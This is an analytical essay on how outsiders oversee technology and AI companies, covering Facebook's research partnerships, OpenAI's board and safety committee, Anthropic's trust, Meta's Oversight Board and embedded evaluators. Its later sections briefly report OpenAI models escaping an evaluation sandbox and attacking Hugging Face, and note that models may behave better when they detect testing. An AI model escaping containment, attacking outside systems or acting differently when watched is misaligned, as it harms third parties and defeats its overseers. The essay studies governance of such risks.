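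Companies seldom give one person both access to internal information and freedom to publish. In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (2019), Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, write that independent academics can publish what they like but see little, while employees and consultants see what they need but usually have to ask the company before they publish. King and Persily proposed giving access to one group of academics and freedom to publish to another. Facebook was the first company to try this.

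### Social Science One, 2018 to 2021

King and Persily developed the plan in 2018, a few days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic had sold Facebook users' data to a political consultancy. Their organisation, Social Science One, had a commission of senior scholars. The commission's core members would sign non-disclosure agreements, see whatever internal information they needed and give up the right to publish from it. They would then choose questions that Facebook's data could answer and invite other researchers to apply. Successful applicants would receive a particular dataset and could publish without Facebook's approval. Eight foundations with differing politics, including the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network, pooled their money to pay for the research.

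Facebook kept some control. It chose the co-chairs, King and Persily themselves, together with the foundations. It also agreed the general topic and could block a project that touched on litigation, privacy or trade secrets. It wanted the research to be "entirely prospective", about upcoming elections, which excluded the 2016 vote that had caused much of the public concern. In return, the commission had the unusual power, and the duty, to say publicly and without permission if Facebook withheld information the commission needed.

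This design protected researchers from having their findings suppressed, but Facebook was slow to supply the data. In August 2019 the foundations complained that the 83 scholars they were funding had received only part of what Facebook had promised, and recommended winding down the programme unless the rest arrived by 30 September. Nelson (2019) made the deadline public in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* and promised the scholars their full grants regardless. Facebook missed the deadline, and the Hewlett Foundation and the other funders declined to extend their support. In December, Social Science One's co-chairs and their European advisers called the situation "untenable" in *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee*.

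Facebook released the full dataset two months later. The public complaint may have sped up the release, but most of the work was already done. Facebook (February 2020) said it had committed more than $11 million and more than 20 full-time staff to the project over two years. According to King and Persily, in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, the work took twenty months instead of the two they had expected, mostly because of negotiations over privacy law. Facebook had paid a $5 billion fine after Cambridge Analytica and sometimes argued that the law barred researchers from analysing data on individuals, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed with that reading of the law, but conceded that they would not bear the consequences if they were wrong.

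The compromise was differential privacy, a set of techniques that add random noise to data and remove some values so that nobody can work out what any one person did. The dataset covered 38 million web links, each shared publicly on Facebook more than 100 times, and included counts of who viewed, clicked and shared them. The noise matters little for a popular link but can hide a small group altogether. It can also bias results, because in a simple analysis random error in measuring a cause makes its effect look smaller than it is. In research on harm, that would favour the company. King and his colleagues wrote software to correct for this.

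A worse problem came to light in September 2021, when *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reported that the data covered only about half of Facebook's American users. The company had left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect, and researchers had been using the data for about two years. King and Persily had intended the commission to vouch for the data, but access to Facebook's staff was evidently no substitute for an audit. *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (ETCentric, 2021) credits the discovery to Fabio Giglietto, an Italian academic. He was one of the advisers who signed the December 2019 protest, which asked for independent auditors because every finding depended on trusting the platform's data.

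The error does not seem to have been an attempt to hide anything, since it made Facebook look worse. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with corrected data, and the share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. That was still higher than the share for Facebook as a whole, which was about 2.5% in a representative sample, because fake news is more likely than other material to pass the dataset's threshold of 100 public shares.

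### The 2020 US election study

For the 2020 election, Facebook, which renamed itself Meta the following year, worked more closely with academics. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who chaired committees of Social Science One, picked 15 more researchers to join them. Facebook (August 2020) promised not to pay them or restrict their questions and conclusions. Working with Meta's own researchers, they could change what consenting users saw, which no outsider can do alone. Some participants deactivated their accounts, and others received their feed in chronological order or without reshared posts. The first four papers came out in July 2023. Several of the changes had altered what people saw but had not measurably reduced political polarisation.

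According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the study's rules let the academics choose the questions and study designs, and Meta could refuse only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons. The academic lead authors had final control over the text. But Meta paid for the study, and only its staff handled users' raw data. The academics could check the code and watch by screen share as Meta's researchers ran it. That helped them find mistakes in the analysis, but they still had to trust that the underlying data were complete, as users of the Social Science One dataset had done.

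The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison (not the Wagner who wrote about ethics as an escape from regulation). He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In *Science*, he called the research rigorous and trustworthy but advised against using the project as a model because the academics had "independence by permission". He explained his reasons at length to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

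Meta would not let the academics invent new features to test, so they could study what happened when Facebook took something away, but not whether a differently built Facebook would do less harm. The academics also depended on knowing what to ask for. One team wanted data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that network data would have been possible, and that another paper in the project was using a different kind. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. He could not tell whether this was such a case or a misunderstanding. A right to ask questions is much less useful to people who do not know what data exists, a problem the commission at Social Science One was meant to solve.

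Wagner also noted that Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, which they expected to show the smallest effects. There was a good practical reason for this, since experiments are quicker to analyse, and the academics agreed. Still, the first headlines were favourable to Meta. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, presented the results as further evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation, which both Wagner and *Science* thought went beyond the findings. The academics had persuaded Meta to delay his statement until the papers were published, but they had no say over its contents. Papers were still appearing in July 2026, when one reported that most users had rarely seen untrustworthy content and that removing it had not measurably changed their beliefs. An outside researcher warned in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to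 untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that platforms might use the study to clear themselves.

The most serious criticism is that Meta changed Facebook's normal feed, in which an algorithm ranks the posts, during one of the experiments. Between September and December 2020, Guess and colleagues compared this feed with a chronological one. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the normal feed, so the algorithm seemed to protect users. However, their paper did not report that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the normal feed in those months to limit false claims about the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

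If the emergency changes cut the normal feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the gap between the feeds would have been about 22% without them, instead of 41%. This is a rough estimate, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods only partly match. The experiment is still a fair comparison of the two feeds during those weeks, but it is much weaker evidence about the feed that Facebook users had before the election, or after Meta withdrew the changes in early 2021.

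Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. ADM+S reports that Meta responded to the criticism by saying it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time. If so, the academics could have told their readers, and they share responsibility for the omission with Meta. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of the project's academics, later rejected a related charge that the project had let its industry partner control how variables were coded, but they agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. The critics objected in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that the research relied on the platform's own classifiers, which makes it hard to replicate, and that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency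 changes. The second objection is hard to answer, because authors with the final say over their text could have added a sentence about the changes.

Bagchi and colleagues made their discovery using the dataset Facebook had released through Social Science One, and Meta neither oversaw nor reviewed their work. Despite its delays, Social Science One had given outsiders data they could use to correct the later partnership's work. By 2024, however, Facebook had not updated the dataset for two years.

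### Grants, institutes and second jobs

A company can also influence university research by paying for it. In 2019, Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. Researchers, like paid advisers, can be influenced by the hope that their funding will be renewed, even if the sponsor never sees a manuscript. ALLEA (2025), the federation of European academies, lists conflicts of interest and undue limits on academic freedom among the risks of working with companies.

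*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known count of such ties, found that 58% of computer science faculty working on AI ethics at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had funding from large technology companies. It defined both categories broadly, counting anyone with at least one paper on ethics or social effects since 2015 as an AI ethics researcher and any grant or award as funding, even for unrelated work. Abdalla and Abdalla also noted that these companies fund a great deal of AI research, whether or not it concerns ethics.

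Newer counts cover all AI research or one branch of it, so they do not update the 58% figure. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that more than a third of the papers on language technology published in 2024 had an author from industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 acknowledged company funding, a share that had fallen slightly since 2020. Much of the difference comes from what the two studies count, since a company's employee can write a paper without acknowledging a grant.

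*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined whether any author of 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. At least one author had such a tie in 49% of the articles, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20%. Most individual authors had no tie, but those with six or more articles in these journals almost always did. Editors with recent ties handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor, and the journals disclosed none of these editors' ties.

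These figures count someone who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee the same as someone with ten years of grants from Meta, so they overstate how many researchers depend on a company. They may also miss many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

The same study found that articles with industry ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and scarce in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. A company could produce this pattern by supporting scientists whose topics and methods already suit it, without asking them to change their papers, though the pattern doesn't prove that companies steered anyone. An ethics institute could likewise publish only honest papers and still leave out the questions its sponsor would least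 like answered.

Academics have reason to work with companies because universities lack what the research needs. Gnewuch and Ruas name large datasets, computing power and skilled staff, all held by a few companies. Wagner doubted that the academics could have done the 2020 study any other way. People who have built large AI models are also likely to ask better questions about them than people who have only read about them. If academics refused all contact, the research would be left to company employees, who need approval to publish. These are good reasons to accept data and computing power but weaker reasons to accept a salary. The 2020 team showed that academics can accept a company's data without accepting a salary, though Wagner noted that scholars at poorer institutions could not afford to do so.

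Some professors now hold both university and company posts. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) describes several cases at Harvard. The university's Catalyst Professorships, launched in 2024, encourage faculty to maintain ties with the private sector. Two of the first three Catalyst Professors work in AI. Boaz Barak is also on OpenAI's technical staff, and Michael Brenner does research for Google. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, advised Harvard's largest faculty on AI and helped it obtain access to models including Anthropic's Claude. In October 2026, less than three weeks after Harvard announced he was leaving that role, he joined the trust that appoints a majority of Anthropic's board. His successor as adviser, Douglas Finkbeiner, had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic. Mariano-Florentino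 Cuéllar, a member of Harvard's highest governing body, sat on the same trust until August, when he became Anthropic's head of global affairs.

The Crimson does not report that any of them favoured a company in a decision for Harvard, and their knowledge of the industry is presumably part of why both sides want them. But these ties could discourage a junior researcher at Harvard from publishing a damaging finding about Anthropic, even if nobody applies pressure. The researcher may need help from an adviser who recently worked at Anthropic, and one of the company's executives sits on the university's governing body. A professor with a company job also faces the limit that King and Persily described, because he usually can't publish what he learns as an employee.

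### Access by law in the European Union

Companies can also stop giving researchers access. Meta set up no such partnership for the 2024 election, as Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* points out. King and Persily concluded in 2020 that governments should require platforms to share data with independent academics. The European Union has since done so through Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers a right to request non-public data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to study risks to society.

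Researchers apply to a national regulator instead of the company, and the regulator in the country where the platform is based, often Ireland, makes the decision. Applicants must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. They must also disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from the Croatian regulator HAKOM. The platform can ask for changes if it does not hold the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it has to suggest an alternative. Researchers have a full information right because the regulator, not the platform, makes the final decision.

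The Digital Services Act has been slow to give researchers data. The application portal opened on 28 October 2025. One team applied for TikTok data that day and was rejected on 19 February 2026, according to its members' account in *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026). The application failed on five of seven conditions, including proof of independence and of data security. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot programme on how to implement the rules, so applicants without that experience will probably struggle as well. By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained access, according to a European Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). The official added that the process was improving. Social Science One took twenty months to deliver its main dataset,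 so seven months without data does not yet show that the law has failed.

The ties that Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted could also make the law hard to apply. Some of the best-known researchers in the field may not qualify if regulators interpret independence from commercial interests strictly, but the condition will mean little if they interpret it loosely. Enforcement is also a problem. A separate rule in Article 40 covers data that is already public, and Democracy Reporting International's *Access Granted* found that platforms applied it too inconsistently for civil society groups to systematically follow public debate across platforms during the 2024 European elections.

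The right covers only platforms and search engines, so researchers who want to study an AI model that is part of neither still depend on its developer. It also applies only to data that a company holds, so Article 40 does not oblige Meta to switch off its algorithm for a random group of users. Researchers who want to repeat the 2020 experiments would still have to ask Meta.

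## Outside seats with legal power at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

A company cannot lawfully ignore a majority of its directors, though it can ignore an adviser or refuse a researcher. Directors vote on the company's largest decisions, including who runs it, and owe it legal duties of care and loyalty. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, also lets a director inspect a corporation's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and go to court if managers refuse.

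Directors' duties matter only if somebody can enforce them. In an ordinary company the shareholders can, and Anthropic argued in 2023 that this pushes directors to put shareholders' money first. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has no shareholders, so Delaware's attorney general acts for its beneficiaries instead. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes those beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board are not directors of the company, and neither are the members of Meta's Oversight Board. Their powers come from agreements that the companies helped to write, and so depend heavily on the exact terms.

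### OpenAI's directors and the dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Three ran the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University. The board could dismiss Altman, but the outsiders held only half the votes, so they needed an insider to join them.

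Toner said on a podcast, The TED AI Show, in May 2024 that the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. She said Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in the company. By her account, he also gave them inaccurate information several times about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well these worked. She said that after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

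If this is accurate, the directors' right to inspect records helped them little, because people can ask only for what they suspect exists. Meta's academic partners had the same difficulty. The directors got their evidence from executives. Sutskever later testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the outside directors' request, relying largely on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, which covers the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Apparently, he served on the board with the outside directors for much of that year while he had doubts they needed to hear.

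On 17 November the three outsiders and Sutskever dismissed Altman, saying without giving examples that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and offered them jobs. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of staff shares. Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed on a new board.

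The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The summary also stated that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, later answered Toner in *The Economist*. They wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming, and pointed out that ChatGPT ran on a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

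These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Toner's main complaint, that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, can fairly be called a breakdown of trust. The summary did not settle whether he had misled them on the points she listed. Testimony at the 2026 trial gave her some support. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former directors criticised Altman's honesty, and Murati said he did not always tell the truth. Altman himself said there had surely been times in his life when he did not, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), but this proves little because almost anyone under oath would have to say the same.

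OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Sam Altman, and nobody disputed its votes, but it lacked the support to keep him out. It lost because the company's value depended on employees who could leave, and the directors had given them no reason to accept the decision. An outside director who expects to use such a power may need evidence that can persuade employees as well as fellow directors.

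### The safety committee under Zico Kolter

OpenAI's present safety committee began with little independence. When the company formed it in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member (OpenAI, 2024). In September the company replaced it with a version that did not include him. The new chair, Zico Kolter, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI stated that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

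The attorneys general of Delaware and California made this arrangement harder to undo. In October 2025 they let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. In exchange, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep the sole power to appoint the company's directors, who may consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. The safety committee stayed with the nonprofit and can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

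Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had (Fortune, 2025). He is probably right about the power to delay releases. But in 2024 OpenAI could have changed the committee's terms whenever it liked, and now it would have to answer to two state officials for doing so.

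Kolter has a strong right to information, with one gap. He receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. If managers keep something from the directors, as Toner says Altman did, Kolter does not get it either. The nonprofit also has access to the company's models and employees, so the committee could investigate for itself if its members had the time.

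The committee has used its power. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed models many other times. He also said that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and counts it in OpenAI's favour. The testimony is the clearest evidence from any of these companies that an outside body has held up an AI model. OpenAI could not simply set aside the committee's requests, as it could its well-being council's objection to the erotic mode.

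Still, nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long. The two requests may date from before the 2025 agreements. Kolter's description would fit either a three-day delay for a missing test result or a three-month delay for a redesign. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything OpenAI would be reluctant to do.

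A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 software agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise they were its own. Its responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. By early September, it was not publicly known whether the committee had played any part in the decisions before the attack or had heard of the earlier escapes.

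The models did this damage before their release, and the committee's only documented interventions concern releases. Its formal remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, but it would have to know what happens in the company from week to week to use that part. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have staff of their own. OpenAI also has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security".

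The committee also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other internal bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they report that former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts as they used to. They deny being the source of a press leak. They are one side in a dispute over their jobs, but if they are right that employees are afraid, the committee has lost some of the access that mattered most in 2023, when the directors heard about Altman from his own executives.

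### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic placed its outsiders one step further from management. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect directors, who oversee the managers. The trust cannot approve a model or dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 and changed the rules around it before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for that sale, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" and independent.

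Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The 2023 rules required them to consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, adds from the final prospectus that they give advance notice to the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Companies listed on Nasdaq normally need independent directors for this job, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The exemption allows an executive to sit on the committee and hear about new trustees before their appointment.

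Trustees own no Anthropic shares. They earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, as The Information reported in August 2026, many times the $15,000 that Axon paid its advisers. Because the other trustees decide whether to renew a trustee's term, the pay gives management less influence over that trustee than it would if the chief executive approved each term.

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, though one of the four seats requires an additional approval. All shareholders with ordinary votes elect the other three, but the founders control that vote. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits. New share issues cannot dilute it. The share lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas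 from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If most founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's.

The 50.1% does not let the founders elect the trust's four directors, so in principle the trust can outvote them on the board, but it had a sitting majority only briefly. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug maker Novartis, joined. The trust's right to four seats dates from February 2026, and one of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. That left three trust directors and three others, with the chief executive breaking ties, as loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found in the company's certificate of incorporation. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, but it was still empty in early October, and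 they have not explained the delay.

Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance about certain actions, though this requirement alone does not let the trust block them. According to loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, these actions include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but The Information counted only one major formal power, the election of directors. Both descriptions may be reasonable, since trustees can press the directors they elected to vote down a plan.

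The trustees can get other information through an agreement with the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a broad power to request whatever is reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer information or when the effort would be clearly unreasonable. Few external members have such a broad right to information. It is not public whether the trustees have ever used it or been refused.

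### Who can overrule the trust

Morley and colleagues advised Anthropic on the design, so they know it well and have an interest in defending it. They describe three ways to change the trust under the 2023 terms. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also do so, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

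The third way has attracted the most criticism, because a trust that shareholders can undo protects the public only while shareholders put up with it. Morley and colleagues regard it as a failsafe, because the trustees choose their own successors, nobody had tried such a body in an AI company before, and a mistake in its design could otherwise be permanent. The required supermajority also rises over time, as the technology becomes more powerful and commitment matters more. This is a reasonable argument for having some way to correct the trust, but a weaker one for leaving the correction to people with a financial stake. Neither Anthropic's 2023 announcement nor the lawyers' article gave the size of the supermajority, so readers could not judge how hard it would be for shareholders to change the trust.

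They could not judge it much better three years later. Shortly before the share offering, loops examined the certificate and found that it gave shareholders no way to override the trust. The certificate allowed the trust's special share to be converted into ordinary ones, but only with the trust's consent. He concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

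In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of Anthropic's filing for the offering that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The filing creates Class E shares, which give employees other than the founders a vote on certain limited matters, probably including changes to the trust.

If Mowshowitz is right, the threat to the trust now comes from the founders rather than large investors, who were the obvious worry in 2023. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic just after the offering, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. The founders include the chief executive and the president, whose work the trust's directors supervise. They would need the employees' support, which could be a safeguard because many employees joined for the company's mission. At OpenAI, however, more than nine in ten employees sided with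 the chief executive against the outside directors within days. Anthropic's rules may give a similar alliance of founders and employees a lawful way to prevail over the trust.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* presents the founders' extra votes as protection against outside shareholders. The votes may also serve the trust's purpose, because a founder who wants to delay a model for safety reasons no longer has to fear that investors will vote in new directors. But the trust would matter most if the founders themselves put speed first, and then their votes would count against it.

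Mowshowitz also argues that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support this view. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, who joined in June 2026, used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is a physicist. All have held serious responsibilities, but none made a career in AI safety research, unlike Paul Christiano, who was one of the first trustees.

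### Overseers who change jobs

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in 2026 and left the trust that August to run Anthropic's global affairs. When he was appointed as a trustee, Anthropic praised his background in law, governance and international affairs, so the company may simply have wanted the same skills full-time. There is no public sign that he favoured management as a trustee.

The risk lies mostly with other trustees, who now know that an executive post is a realistic next step. The ban on owning shares does not address this, because executives usually receive shares after they arrive. A cooling-off period like those in OpenAI's protocols for its assessors would have prevented a direct move. Cuéllar's departure also left only three of the five seats filled until Stubbs arrived, and during those weeks two trustees could choose a new one. One seat was still vacant at the time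 of the offering.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, was one of Anthropic's first trustees, and joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and Kolter's committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 15% within three years and writes that the industry, OpenAI included, is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. OpenAI probably would not have chosen him if it had wanted only a reassuring name. His old ties to the company would count against him on a disclosure form, but because of them he also knows what to ask for.

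Christiano's appointment may also have met one of the attorneys general's conditions. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. Kolter had been the only one. The two directors OpenAI added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Christiano mentions only the nonprofit board in his statement, which suggests he is the second director but does not confirm it.

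### Meta's Oversight Board

The members of Meta's Oversight Board have binding authority over individual posts on Meta's platforms, but no say in who runs the company. Under the board's charter, Meta must restore or remove a post as the board decides, unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, but Meta only has to reply publicly to those recommendations. In 2019 Meta put $130 million into the trust that pays for the board, and in 2022 it promised another $150 million, but it decides whether to pay again when the fund runs low.

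One case from Cambodia involved both kinds of power. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta left it up as newsworthy. In June the board overruled the company and urged it to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta took down the video, as required, but declined to suspend his accounts.

The board's recommendations sometimes influence Meta's policies. In February 2024 the board ruled on a misleadingly edited video of President Biden and called Meta's policy on manipulated media incoherent, partly because it covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said. Two months later Meta said it would label a much wider range of manipulated media and credited the board's advice. But Meta had announced a plan to label AI-generated images the day after the ruling, too soon for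 the ruling to have caused it. Some change was therefore coming anyway, though the board probably affected the details.

Facebook has also given the board misleading answers. In 2021, while reviewing Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, the board asked about cross-check, a system that gave posts by prominent users extra review. Facebook replied that the system affected a small number of decisions. That September the Wall Street Journal, using documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen, reported that cross-check covered at least 5.8 million users. The board said publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. As at OpenAI, the outside members learned what they needed from an insider, in this case only after a newspaper had published it.

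On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful conduct. These were among the largest changes to its content policy since the Oversight Board began work. Meta did not ask the board for an advisory opinion first, although the charter allows it to. In April the board criticised Meta for acting hastily and outside its usual procedure, and asked it to assess the effects of the changes on human rights. A body that interprets a company's rules loses much of its influence when the company is free to rewrite them. In this case, the board could still rule on individual posts under the new rules but could not restore the old ones.

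### Which powers outsiders have used

| Power | Holder | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | OpenAI's board in 2023 | Once, reversed after five days |
| Delay a model's release | OpenAI's safety committee | Two formal requests, plus delays caused by questions; details unpublished |
| Order safeguards during development | OpenAI's safety committee | None known |
| Elect directors | Anthropic's trust | Several times, with one seat empty for months in 2026 |
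| Remove directors | Anthropic's trust | None known |
| Overrule the trust | Anthropic's founders and employees, on Mowshowitz's reading | None known |
| Reverse a decision on a post | Meta's Oversight Board | Regularly, with published reasons |

The trustees' powers to remove Anthropic's directors and to request information may influence the board even when unused. Directors may take the trust's purpose more seriously because the trustees could replace them. Outsiders cannot tell how much effect the powers have, if any, because nobody publishes what the trustees asked for or what the directors voted against.

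Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Meta's board comes closest to that standard, since anyone can read its rulings and check whether a post is still online. But its binding power is the narrowest in the table and constrains Meta the least. OpenAI's committee has a power that could constrain the company far more, but the public learned how often it had been used only because Musk sued and a lawyer asked Kolter under oath.

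## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

OpenAI's safety committee can delay a model's release, but its part-time members depend on managers for most of what they know. Embedded evaluators see much more, but they have no board seat and can only assess and report. Six people from METR began working inside Anthropic in October 2026, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations the following month. Embedded evaluation is the fullest test so far of what real access to information achieves.

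### What outside testers saw before

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had more access than such tests typically allowed. Through a software connection, it could use the final model and a version without the usual guardrails, and read the model's raw reasoning (METR 2026). OpenAI also answered questions about risk. However, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication.

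Testers may not get to check the version that the public will use. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the safeguards that stop people from using GPT-5.5 for hacking. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration, so everyone else had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

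More time with the finished model would solve only part of the problem. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model can do serious harm while only the company's own staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may behave unusually well if it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI was still evaluating the models that attacked Hugging Face, so, Apollo argues, no test of a finished model could have caught the problem.

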